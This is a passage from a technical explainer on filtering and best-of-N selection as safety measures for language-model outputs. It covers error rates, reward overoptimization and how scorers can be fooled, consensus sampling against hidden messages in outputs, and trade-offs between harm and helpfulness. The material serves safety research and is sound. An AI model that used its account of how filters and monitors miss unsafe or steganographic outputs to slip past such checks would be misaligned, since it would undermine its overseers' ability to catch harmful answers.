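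The trial also gives reason to doubt that the extra votes made answers safer. The six-vote filter passed 19.0% of unsafe drafts, almost the same as the 18.4% estimated for one check. At the single-check rates, 3.2% of answers from the trial's drafts would be unsafe, the same share as with six votes, but each answer would take the equivalent of about 2.9 plain generations instead of 10.8. The extra votes did nearly eliminate false rejections, from an estimated 5% of safe drafts to one in 969. The comparison is rough because the 18.4% estimate comes from only 11 unsafe drafts. A rule that needed more approvals would have been stricter, but Watts and Sokol chose this one partly because it would let enough errors through to measure.

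They also used their models to predict the cost of much lower failure rates. A failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as running without checks according to the simple model, and about 160 times as much according to the second. Eleven unsafe drafts are too few to support these predictions. If every check approved 5% of all unsafe drafts, a sample of 11 would include none of those drafts 57% of the time. In that case, both models would predict that enough votes could make the failure rate arbitrarily low, although the true unsafe share could never fall below about 1.4%.

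### Retries shift the answers towards harder prompts

Across a set of prompts, the share of accepted answers that are unsafe can rise with N, even though it stays constant for each prompt. Later retries mostly add accepted answers for the harder prompts, where safe attempts are often rare and an accepted answer is therefore more likely to be unsafe.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this effect in programming. The filter was the unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) that came with two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. A much larger set of tests was then used to check whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was meant to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the mistake.

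They illustrate the effect with a model of two kinds of task, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them on 87% of attempts. It solves the hard ones on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, 3.6% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 62.6% on hard tasks, whatever the number of attempts. The overall figure still rises:

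| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 25.6% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 27.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 28.4% |

Most of the easy tasks pass the filter on the first attempt, and the tasks that pass later are mainly hard ones. Per 100 tasks, the second attempt adds 8.5 correct programs and 6.1 wrong ones, while the third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if computation is unlimited.

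Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. They drew 200 programs per task from four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families and calculated the average reward for every possible cap on attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was large enough, the best cap was zero, meaning the system should not attempt the task. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, such as the Code Llama family. The researchers could not explain the difference.

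A safety system that falls back on a fixed refusal faces a similar choice. When most attempts at a prompt are unsafe, refusing leaves the user without an answer, but retrying may release a harmful one. A single retry cap for all prompts may be harmless on ordinary questions but too high on adversarial ones. The right cap depends on the filter and on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a refusal, so the benchmark results don't show where a safety system should set it.

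### The filter's error rates change with the base model

Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. For some weak models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. No number of retries could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because retries cannot raise the accuracy of accepted programs on any one task.

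Iyengar reports an apparently opposite trend on HumanEval, where the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but he measures a_b, the acceptance rate of wrong programs, whereas their main result concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on b.

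A strong model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests than a weak model's, yet make up a smaller share of its accepted programs because it writes far fewer of them. Suppose a weak model writes wrong programs 80% of the time and the tests accept 5% of those wrong programs, while a strong model writes wrong programs 10% of the time and the tests accept 30% of those. If the tests accept every correct program, 16.7% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3.2% of the strong model's.

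Anyone who replaces the base model should therefore measure the filter's error rates again. Iyengar found that resetting the filter's threshold can sometimes correct for the change, though a pass/fail test has no threshold to reset. He compared two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which give each answer a score. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9.

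### When the filter rejects safe answers

False rejections matter when few attempts are available, because a retry loop can recover from one only if a later attempt passes. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI agent tried to fix software bugs, and a model accepted or rejected each fix. With only one attempt per bug, filtering lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them.

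False rejections also matter when they are more common for some kinds of text than for others. Suppose half of the safe answers to a prompt mention a particular group, and the filter accepts 50% of those but 95% of the rest. Only 34% of the safe answers that the system returns will mention the group, regardless of the number of attempts.

Welbl and colleagues studied this risk in 2021 with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters. Their retry loop, capped at four attempts, accepted a continuation if a toxicity classifier scored it below 0.01. They evaluated the loop with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5. The loop reduced this share from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts.

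Human raters agreed that the loop and the other methods in the study reduced toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Mentions of identity groups were a common cause of this disagreement. For a model trained only on heavily filtered text, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

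Base rates alone could produce much of this disagreement. With the single-check rates from the password experiment, 17% of rejections are mistaken when 22% of drafts are unsafe, but the same checker accuracy makes 85% of rejections mistaken when only 1% of drafts are unsafe. As a system gets safer, a larger share of what its classifier flags is harmless, and lowering the classifier's score further may only remove more harmless text.

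Welbl and colleagues also tested whether reducing toxicity made the model worse at handling text about or by particular groups. They measured the loss, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability. Removing toxic documents from the training data raised the loss for all the groups they compared, but it rose more for text about female actors than about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also reports that detoxified models got worse at continuing text in African-American English, because the methods often treated the dialect as a sign of toxicity.

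The evidence on retry loops is weaker. In the tests by Welbl and colleagues, the loop raised the loss per token by a small and similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. They warn that this doesn't rule out bias, because loss is barely affected by what a filter removes. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered system still produces each text at least ε times as often as before, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε) / n. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women actors would raise the loss per token on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046. Comparing acceptance rates between groups would be a better test of a retry loop.

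### Better and more varied checkers

One remedy is a more accurate filter. Halving a_b without changing a_g nearly halves a small unsafe share, which no number of retries can do. This approach may have limits. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

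Another option is to combine several checkers in the hope that they make different mistakes. Iyengar's condition, which follows from the odds formula, is that extra checks reduce the unsafe share only if they multiply a_b by a smaller factor than they multiply a_g. He tested it on recorded verdicts from eight language models judging the answers of Llama 3.1 70B. Each check used one of the eight at random, and the majority decided.

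On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers (a factor of 1.03). The share of problems with a correct final answer hardly changed. A majority vote strengthens whichever judgment most of the judges share, even when it is wrong. Although the judges were different models, at least six of the eight accepted a third of all the wrong answers.

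On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast based on average acceptance rates had predicted 10 points. It was too high for much the same reason as Watts and Sokol's simple model, which is that averaging obscures the questions on which the judges do badly. When Iyengar used the acceptance rates measured for individual answers, the forecast was 4.6 points.

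The eight judges checked mathematics and science, so their results don't show how often safety classifiers share mistakes. A researcher can measure that the same way, by running all the checkers on a labelled set of unsafe answers and counting how many of the answers most checkers accept. If that number is high, adding similar checkers will use more computation but catch few additional unsafe answers.

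### Abstaining when models disagree

A system can also reduce false acceptances by refusing more often. The simplest way is to lower N and refuse when no answer passes. This reduces the number of unsafe answers released, but for each prompt, the share of released answers that are unsafe stays the same.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that abstains without using a filter at all. They are concerned with harms that no inspection of the answer could reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Their method compares the probabilities that several models give to the same answer. Suppose there are m models, of which at least h are safe, though nobody knows which. The method allows R rounds, and each round works as follows:

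1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the m models would have written this answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the h lowest of these values divided by the average of all m.

If no round produces an accepted answer, the system abstains. An answer always passes if all the models assign it the same probability. But suppose two of three models are safe, and one model assigns an answer a probability of 0.3 while the other two each assign it 0.0001. The acceptance probability is then 0.0001 / 0.10007, or about 0.1%.

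The method guarantees a limit on the risk of returning an unsafe answer. In any one round, the probability of drawing and accepting a given answer is the average of the h lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That can't exceed the average over the h safest models, so one round returns an unsafe answer no more often than those models would on average. Over R rounds, the risk is at most R times as high. If the two safe models write unsafe answers 0.1% of the time, the risk over four rounds is at most 0.4%, whatever the third model does.

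The number of rounds, R, plays the same role as N in a retry loop. If Z is the chance that one round succeeds, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, so more rounds mean fewer abstentions but a higher risk. Z depends on how much the models' answers overlap. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, which guarantees an abstention rate of at most 0.9^R. That limit is still 66% after four rounds. It falls to 12% after 20 rounds, but the limit on the risk is then 20 times the risk of the safe models.

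Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the absence of tampered images is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The tampering source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own images probability one and all others zero. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

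For long free-form text, the outputs of even safe models may overlap so little that consensus sampling almost always abstains. Unlike a retry loop, it also needs the models' probabilities. Like a panel of checkers, it is limited by shared mistakes, so it offers little protection against jailbreaks that work on many models, since the models then give the same unsafe answer.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. It stores the answers that fail, and if every round fails, it randomly either abstains or returns one of the stored answers on which the models agreed most. This resembles returning the best-scored failure in an ordinary retry loop and has the same drawback.

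## How choosing the best of N changes the answers

With a pass/fail filter, best-of-N and retry-until-pass return the same answers. Most scorers give graded ratings, though, so best-of-N also chooses among answers that would all have passed. Retry-until-pass keeps the first attempt whenever the filter accepts it, while best-of-N keeps it only if it outscores the other N − 1. All N attempts come from the same distribution, so each has a 1/N chance of scoring highest, and best-of-N replaces the first attempt with probability 1 − 1/N. With four attempts, this happens 75% of the time, even on a prompt where every attempt is safe.

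The effect depends on how the scorer ranks answers. Consider again a base model that refuses a request 60% of the time, gives a safe and useful answer 20% of the time, and gives an unsafe answer 20% of the time. Suppose the scorer always rates unsafe answers lowest.

| | Refusal | Useful answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 4 attempts | 74.9% | 25.0% | 0.16% |
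| Best-of-4, refusals scored highest | 97.4% | 2.4% | 0.16% |
| Best-of-4, useful answers scored highest | 40.8% | 59.0% | 0.16% |

All three systems are equally safe, so they would have the same attack success rate. But one gives the useful answer about 25 times as often as another.

### How far the answers move from the base model

KL divergence measures the overall change. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the system returns it divided by the probability that the base model writes it. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the system returns, measured in nats. It is zero if the system returns each answer exactly as often as the base model writes it.

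Retry-until-pass with no cap makes every accepted answer 1/s times as likely as under the original model, where s is the pass rate. Its KL divergence from the original model is therefore −ln s, or 0.22 nats at a pass rate of 0.8 and 1.61 at 0.2. No other way of returning only accepted answers has a lower KL divergence, because any other method would also change the proportions among the accepted answers. A cap lowers the KL divergence if the system returns its last failed attempt when it reaches the cap. With four attempts and a pass rate of 0.8, the divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.21 nats.

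For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the base model's possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a single random attempt, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner, the highest-scoring of N attempts, has a u below v only if all N attempts do, which happens with probability v^N. The winner's density at u is therefore N·u^(N − 1), compared with 1 for a single attempt. With four attempts, the very best answers become four times as likely and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the density is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

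| N | First attempt replaced | KL divergence, at most | Pass rate at which unlimited retries change the answers as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 nats | 82% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.64 nats | 53% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 1.20 nats | 30% |
| 16 | 93.8% | 1.84 nats | 16% |
| 64 | 98.4% | 3.17 nats | 4% |

Retry-until-pass barely changes the base model's answers on an ordinary question where nearly every attempt passes, and changes them substantially only where most attempts fail. Best-of-N changes the answers by about the same amount on every prompt where they vary, including prompts that carry no risk.

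KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. In the example above, if the scorer gives all answers of the same type the same score, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.41 nats when refusals score highest and 0.47 nats when useful answers do. These figures are close, even though the two systems serve users very differently.

### Why the formula is an upper limit

The derivation assumes that no two attempts tie in the ranking, but base models repeat some answers word for word, and scorers can give different answers the same score. Suppose the base model has only two answers to a prompt and gives each half the time. Best-of-16 returns the better one in all but about 1 in 65,000 cases, but this only doubles its probability. The KL divergence is therefore about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, well below the 1.84 nats given by the formula.

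Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the true KL divergence never exceeds the formula. An answer that the base model often gives fills a whole stretch of the ranking. The formula treats copies near the top of that stretch as more likely to be chosen than copies near the bottom, but the copies are identical, so one average factor applies to the probability of them all. This averaging can only reduce the KL divergence. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long, varied answers and too high for a prompt that usually gets the same stock refusal.

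Ties have the same effect. With a pass/fail score and a pass rate of 0.8, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, the same as retrying until a pass. Researchers who report ln N − (N − 1)/N as the measured distance from the base model can therefore give a figure several times too large.

Best-of-N also makes any single answer at most N times as likely as it is in one attempt, because it can return only an answer that appears among the N attempts. If the base model writes a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, the chance that best-of-16 returns it is at most 16 in 100,000, even if the scorer wrongly ranks it first every time.

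### Why more attempts can make the answers worse

A scorer's rating reflects an answer's true quality plus some error. The highest-rated attempt tends to be good, but its rating also tends to overstate its quality.

A larger N can improve the chosen answer even when the scorer overrates it. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. The best of 16 attempts by true quality would be 1.77 standard deviations above average. The attempt that the scorer picks would be 1.25 above average, and its score would overstate its quality by the same amount. The error reduces the gain from selection, but the true quality of the chosen attempt still rises with N.

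Quality falls when the highest scores are the least trustworthy. Suppose 79% of attempts are safe, 20% are unsafe and get low scores, and 1% are unsafe but phrased so that the scorer rates them above everything else. Best-of-N returns an unsafe answer if at least one attempt is overrated or all N are low-scoring, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N + 0.2^N. The table compares this with retry-until-pass. Retry-until-pass uses the same scorer, with a threshold that accepts both safe and overrated attempts, and returns the last failure if none passes.

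| N | Unsafe answers, best-of-N | Unsafe answers, retry-until-pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 1.3% |

In this example, best-of-N is safest with three attempts, and by 64 it is less safe than the unmodified base model. Retry-until-pass also accepts overrated answers, but it doesn't rank them above safe ones, so their share settles at 1 in 80. Best-of-N does better if the scorer's top ratings are its most reliable. For example, when clearly safe answers score highest and doubtful ones only just pass the threshold, best-of-N avoids the doubtful answers that a retry loop would accept.

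Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard account of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller scorers on its labels, and ran best-of-N with those scorers. As selection became stronger, the small scorers' ratings kept rising, but the large model's rating of the same answers rose, levelled off and then fell. They fitted the gain in the large model's rating from best-of-N with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer.

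On this curve, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so reaching that point can take far more attempts than reaching the peak. If quality peaked at N = 64, the gain would reach zero at about 890,000 attempts. Quality falls much faster in the invented example because 1% of all attempts can fool the scorer completely. Gao and colleagues' experiments measured general answer quality, so they don't show how common such attempts are under a safety scorer, especially when an attacker has written the prompt to produce them.

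*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when best-of-N is the right choice. The answer depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. If good answers are rare, N has to be large to include one, but a large N also makes it more likely that the scorer mistakenly rates a bad answer highest. The paper proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N can be optimal when coverage is very good. Under weaker, more realistic conditions, it falls short of the best achievable result, and quality declines if N is too large. The paper also proposes an alternative that limits how far selection can shift probability toward answers the base model rarely writes, and proves that extra attempts do not make this method's results worse.

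### Choosing less sharply with soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N attempts and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chance of picking attempt i is proportional to exp(β × scoreᵢ). At β = 0, every attempt is equally likely, so the system behaves like the base model. As β grows, the choice approaches ordinary best-of-N.

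A moderate β limits how far the answers can move. If the scores span a range of U, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

ln N − ln(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−βU))

With 16 attempts and βU = 1, this limit is 0.90 nats, about half the limit for ordinary best-of-16. Pandit and colleagues take their result from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which analyses soft best-of-N. Pandit and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much errors in the scores can change the outcome. For ordinary best-of-N this bound grows with N, so the damage may also grow, but the bound doesn't prove that it does.

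In the invented example, suppose that low-scoring unsafe attempts get 0, safe attempts get 1 and overrated unsafe attempts get 2. With soft selection at β = 2, the unsafe share of returned answers approaches 11.3% as N grows, compared with 100% for ordinary best-of-N. Of that 11.3%, 3.0 points are answers that the scorer correctly rated lowest but soft selection still sometimes picks. Ordinary best-of-3 has an unsafe share of only 3.8%, so soft selection is most useful as protection against choosing N badly.

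Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the same rise and fall in true quality in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They propose tuning either N or how strongly selection favors high-scoring answers, so that true quality stays near its peak. Finding the peak requires an independent measure of true quality on at least a sample of prompts, because the scorer's ratings keep rising after true quality starts to fall.

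### When the best attempt is still unacceptable

Many scorers learn from pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one. Their scores can then rank answers but don't show whether any of them is good enough. Adding 5 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. If all N attempts at a prompt are bad, best-of-N returns the least bad one.

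Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by giving the people who compare answers another option, which is to reject them all. They fix the score of this option at zero. For J answers with scores R₁ to R_J, their scorer models the probability that a person chooses answer i as

exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

where the 1 stands for rejecting everything. A positive score now means that a person would more often choose the answer than reject it, so the scorer can also work as a filter.

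They tested the scorer with a small model, Gemma 3 270M, which they had trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In place of a human, a sentiment classifier labelled each continuation acceptable or unacceptable. They counted a winning answer as a false positive if the scorer rated it above zero but the classifier labelled it unacceptable. With ordinary best-of-N, false positives rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although the average quality of the winners improved.

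The rise in false positives is easiest to see on a prompt with almost no acceptable answers. If the scorer wrongly approves 5% of bad attempts, a single attempt yields a false positive 5% of the time, but the best of 32 does so 81% of the time. The doubling was in bad answers that the scorer approved, as with a pass/fail filter, and doesn't mean that users received twice as many bad answers overall. Ordinary best-of-N always returns an answer, even when the scorer rates every attempt as bad. At N = 32 it returned 387 unacceptable continuations in 2,000 cases, and the scorer had rated 177 of them as bad.

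The remedy splits the N attempts into rounds. After each round, the system stops if the best attempt so far scores above a threshold. If no round succeeds, the system can abstain or return the best attempt anyway. This procedure is retry-until-pass when each round has one attempt and the threshold is fixed, and best-of-N followed by an acceptance test when there is only one round.

The threshold rises with the number of attempts, to compensate for the extra chances of a lucky score. Rho and Lee set it using prompts on which the model rarely wrote anything acceptable. If F(r) is the share of attempts at these prompts that score r or less, the threshold τ after N attempts satisfies

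F(τ)^N = F(0)

This makes the best of N attempts as likely to exceed τ as a single attempt is to exceed zero. For example, if 90% of attempts at hard prompts score below zero, τ for 16 attempts is at about the 99.3rd percentile of the scores.

Checking after each round weakens this protection somewhat, because each check gives a bad answer another chance to pass. In the same example, one check lets a hard prompt through 10% of the time. Two rounds of 16 attempts, each with its own threshold, let it through 14.6% of the time, and eight rounds of 4 about 25% of the time. A designer using several rounds should therefore set higher thresholds than the formula suggests.

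With two rounds of 16, false positives fell 70%, from 210 to 63, but the number of good answers that the system failed to approve rose from 74 to 548. If the system had abstained whenever the best attempt missed the threshold, it would have given no answer in 44% of cases, even though the best attempt was acceptable in most of them. The unacceptable share of approved answers fell from 12.0% to 5.6%. The experiment used one small model and simulated human preferences about tone, so it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how the method would handle dangerous requests.

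### Scoring for safety and helpfulness together

A system that uses best-of-N for safety also has to decide how much helpfulness counts. Designers commonly use one of three rules:

- **Safety score alone:** return the attempt with the lowest harm score.
- **Filter, then rank:** discard attempts whose harm exceeds a limit, and return the most helpful of the rest.
- **Weighted score:** return the attempt with the highest value of helpfulness − λ × harm, where λ sets how much harm counts.

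Suppose a user says they are locked out of their house and asks how to open the door. The base model writes four answers, and two scorers rate them for helpfulness and harm. The harm limit is 2, and λ is 1.

| Attempt | Content | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses to discuss locks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Suggests a locksmith and checking the other doors | 5 | 1 | 4 |
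| C | Also explains in general how lock picking works | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| D | Gives full instructions for opening common locks without leaving traces | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The safety score alone selects A. The filter removes C and D, and ranking the rest by helpfulness then selects B. The weighted score selects C, because its extra helpfulness outweighs its extra harm.

The weighted rule can return any of the four, depending on λ: D if λ is below 0.4, C if it is between 0.4 and 1.5, B if it is between 1.5 and 4, and A if it is above 4. However, it cannot select some compromises at any λ. If B's helpfulness were 3 instead of 5, no value of λ would select it, although the filter rule still would. The filter rule's weakness is that it treats a harm score of 1.9 as no worse than 0 and a score of 2.1 as disqualifying.

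Ranking answers by safety alone is known to favor evasive ones. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested such a system in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, where people tried to provoke harmful answers. The system drew 16 samples, ranked them by harmlessness using a model trained on human preferences, and showed users only the least harmful. It was the hardest to attack of the systems they tested, but they noted that it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A vague or dismissive answer contains little that a harm scorer would penalize, so if the base model sometimes writes such answers, the ranking will favor them.

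### Choosing the weight on harm

With the weighted rule, the designer has to pick λ without knowing in advance what a given value will do. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that calculates λ instead. The designer sets the highest acceptable average harm score, τ, and LARA looks for the smallest λ that keeps the average within that limit.

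They start from an ideal system that maximises helpfulness, stays close to the base model in KL divergence and keeps average harm within the budget. For a fixed λ, the ideal system returns each answer with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp((helpfulness − λ × harm) / β)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of writing the answer, and β here controls how closely the system has to stay to the base model. Average harm under this formula never increases as λ rises. A program can therefore find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, raising λ when average harm is over budget and lowering it when there is room to spare. The resulting λ acts as a price on harm, set just high enough to keep the average within the budget.

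Chittepu and colleagues estimated λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 attempts each. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and used a value near the top of the resulting range. They then ran best-of-20 with the weighted score. The results for a model based on Llama 3.2 3B show how the downside grows as the budget gets tighter.

| Harm budget (τ) | λ | Average harm score of best-of-20 |
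|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Ranking by helpfulness alone meets the loosest budget, so harm carries no weight there. Near the tightest budgets, reducing average harm by another 0.14 requires λ to grow about tenfold, and helpfulness then has almost no influence on the choice. A budget of −5 cannot be met because selection can only choose from what the base model writes.

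The budget applies to an average, so the selected answers can meet it even if a few are very harmful. The scale is also relative, because the harm scorer learned from pairs of answers, as described above. The researchers set the budget at −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model after considering the harm scores of each model's ordinary answers. Meeting such a budget shows that selection reduced harm scores to a chosen level, which may or may not be safe.

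Whether λ made a visible difference depended on the judge. Two separate models rated the answers for helpfulness and harm, and they scored best-of-20 as very harmful with λ at zero and much less harmful at the calculated value. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answers to the same 1,024 prompts barely changed for either quality. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other two models, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it was mostly rating general quality.

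That may be right, but λ may instead have mainly changed features that affect only certain models' ratings. The scorers were trained on the BeaverTails dataset, and the two rating models come from the research group that made it, so those models may share the scorers' biases. Human ratings of the same answers would help decide between these explanations.

### Penalising harm only above a limit

Pandit and colleagues use a rule that combines the filter with the weighted score:

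helpfulness − λ × max(0, harm − d)

The rule does not penalize harm up to the limit d, and it subtracts λ from the score for each unit of harm above d. In the lock example, with d = 2 and λ = 1, the four attempts score 1, 5, 7 and 4, so the rule selects C. With λ = 5, C's score drops to 3 and the rule selects B, as the filter did. Unlike the filter, this rule still ranks the attempts sensibly when all of them are over the limit.

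They also prove that if at least one attempt is within the limit and λ is at least R/ε, where R is the highest possible helpfulness score, then the winner's harm score exceeds the limit by at most ε. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, λ = 20 keeps the harm score at most 0.5 above the limit. The proof assumes that the attempt within the limit has a helpfulness score of at least zero. If scores can fall as low as −R, λ has to be twice as large. The guarantee covers only the harm score, so an answer that the scorer misjudges can still win.

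This makes the quality of the harm scorer especially important. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs on answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and compared it with the scorer from Safe RLHF, an earlier training method that uses separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The Safe RLHF scorer learned mainly from comparisons between answers. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and lead the scorer to rate a safe answer as unsafe because another was safer. On 1,000 labelled examples, the Safe RLHF scorer caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new scorer missed 8 unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones. In a system that filters for harm first, the older scorer would remove most of the safe answers before helpfulness was considered.

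In a test on 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of one model's selected answers safe (95%), compared with 49 (61%) for Safe RLHF. Both models used best-of-10 sampling, so the difference reflects the two trained models and does not measure what the sampling added.

Another of their experiments suggests that best-of-10 sampling added little. When each model gave a single response to prompts from the same evaluation set, human reviewers judged 93.6% of the new model's responses safe and 64.0% of Safe RLHF's. Both figures are within a few points of the best-of-10 results. The comparison is rough because the prompts were not matched and, with 80 prompts, the Safe RLHF figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. Measuring the effect of best-of-10 sampling would require comparing a single response with the best of ten from the same model on the same prompts.

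### Scoring attempts without a separate scorer

A model's own internal signals can also rank its attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this on models trained by deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about safety policies before it answers. They trained six instruction-following models on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models, some of which were smaller than the models being trained. The trained models often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so best-of-N often had a safe answer to select.

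They thought unsafe answers were remnants of the model's behaviour before this training. They score each attempt by running the trained model and its earlier version on the prompt and answer, then comparing the two models' internal representations of the final token. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system returns the attempt with the lowest similarity, where the two models differ most.

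With eight attempts and representations from the network's twelfth layer, attack success rates fell on average by 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks, relative to a single attempt. Scores also fell by 7.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 11.4% on a general knowledge test. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and benchmark reduced attack success rates by 42% to 56%, but that choice was based on the test results, and Pathmanathan and Huang present those figures as an upper limit.

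Selecting the attempts in which the model was most confident made the answers less safe. Using one confidence measure that helps find correct answers in mathematics raised attack success by between 46% and 87%. After the models went through a further stage of reinforcement learning, the increase on one benchmark was 146%. A ranking rule that works for correctness may therefore not work for safety.

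The similarity score is useful in few cases. On models with ordinary instruction training, it raised or lowered attack success by less than 3%. It also made little difference against an attacker who kept revising the prompt, where success fell from 68% to 66% for one model and stayed at 18% for another. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, the method needs access to the internals of two versions of the model.

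## What repeated sampling costs

A system that runs best-of-N has to generate and score all N attempts before it can return one. A retry loop can stop earlier, but the number of attempts it needs depends on the pass rate, and therefore on which prompts people send.

### The parts of the cost

The model first processes the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results that it needs for every later token. A system that caches these results can reuse them for further attempts at the same prompt. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each token, and has to repeat this work for every attempt. The filter or scorer then processes the prompt and the attempt, usually in a single pass.

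If reading, generating and checking cost R, G and C, then A attempts cost

- A × (R + G + C) without a cache
- R + A × (G + C) if the attempts share a cached prompt

The second formula leaves out the compute used for cached reading, so it slightly underestimates the total. Caching helps most when the prompt is long and the answer is short. It doesn't reduce the compute used for checking, which can be the largest part. In the password experiment, the six checks on each draft used more than eight times as much compute as the draft.

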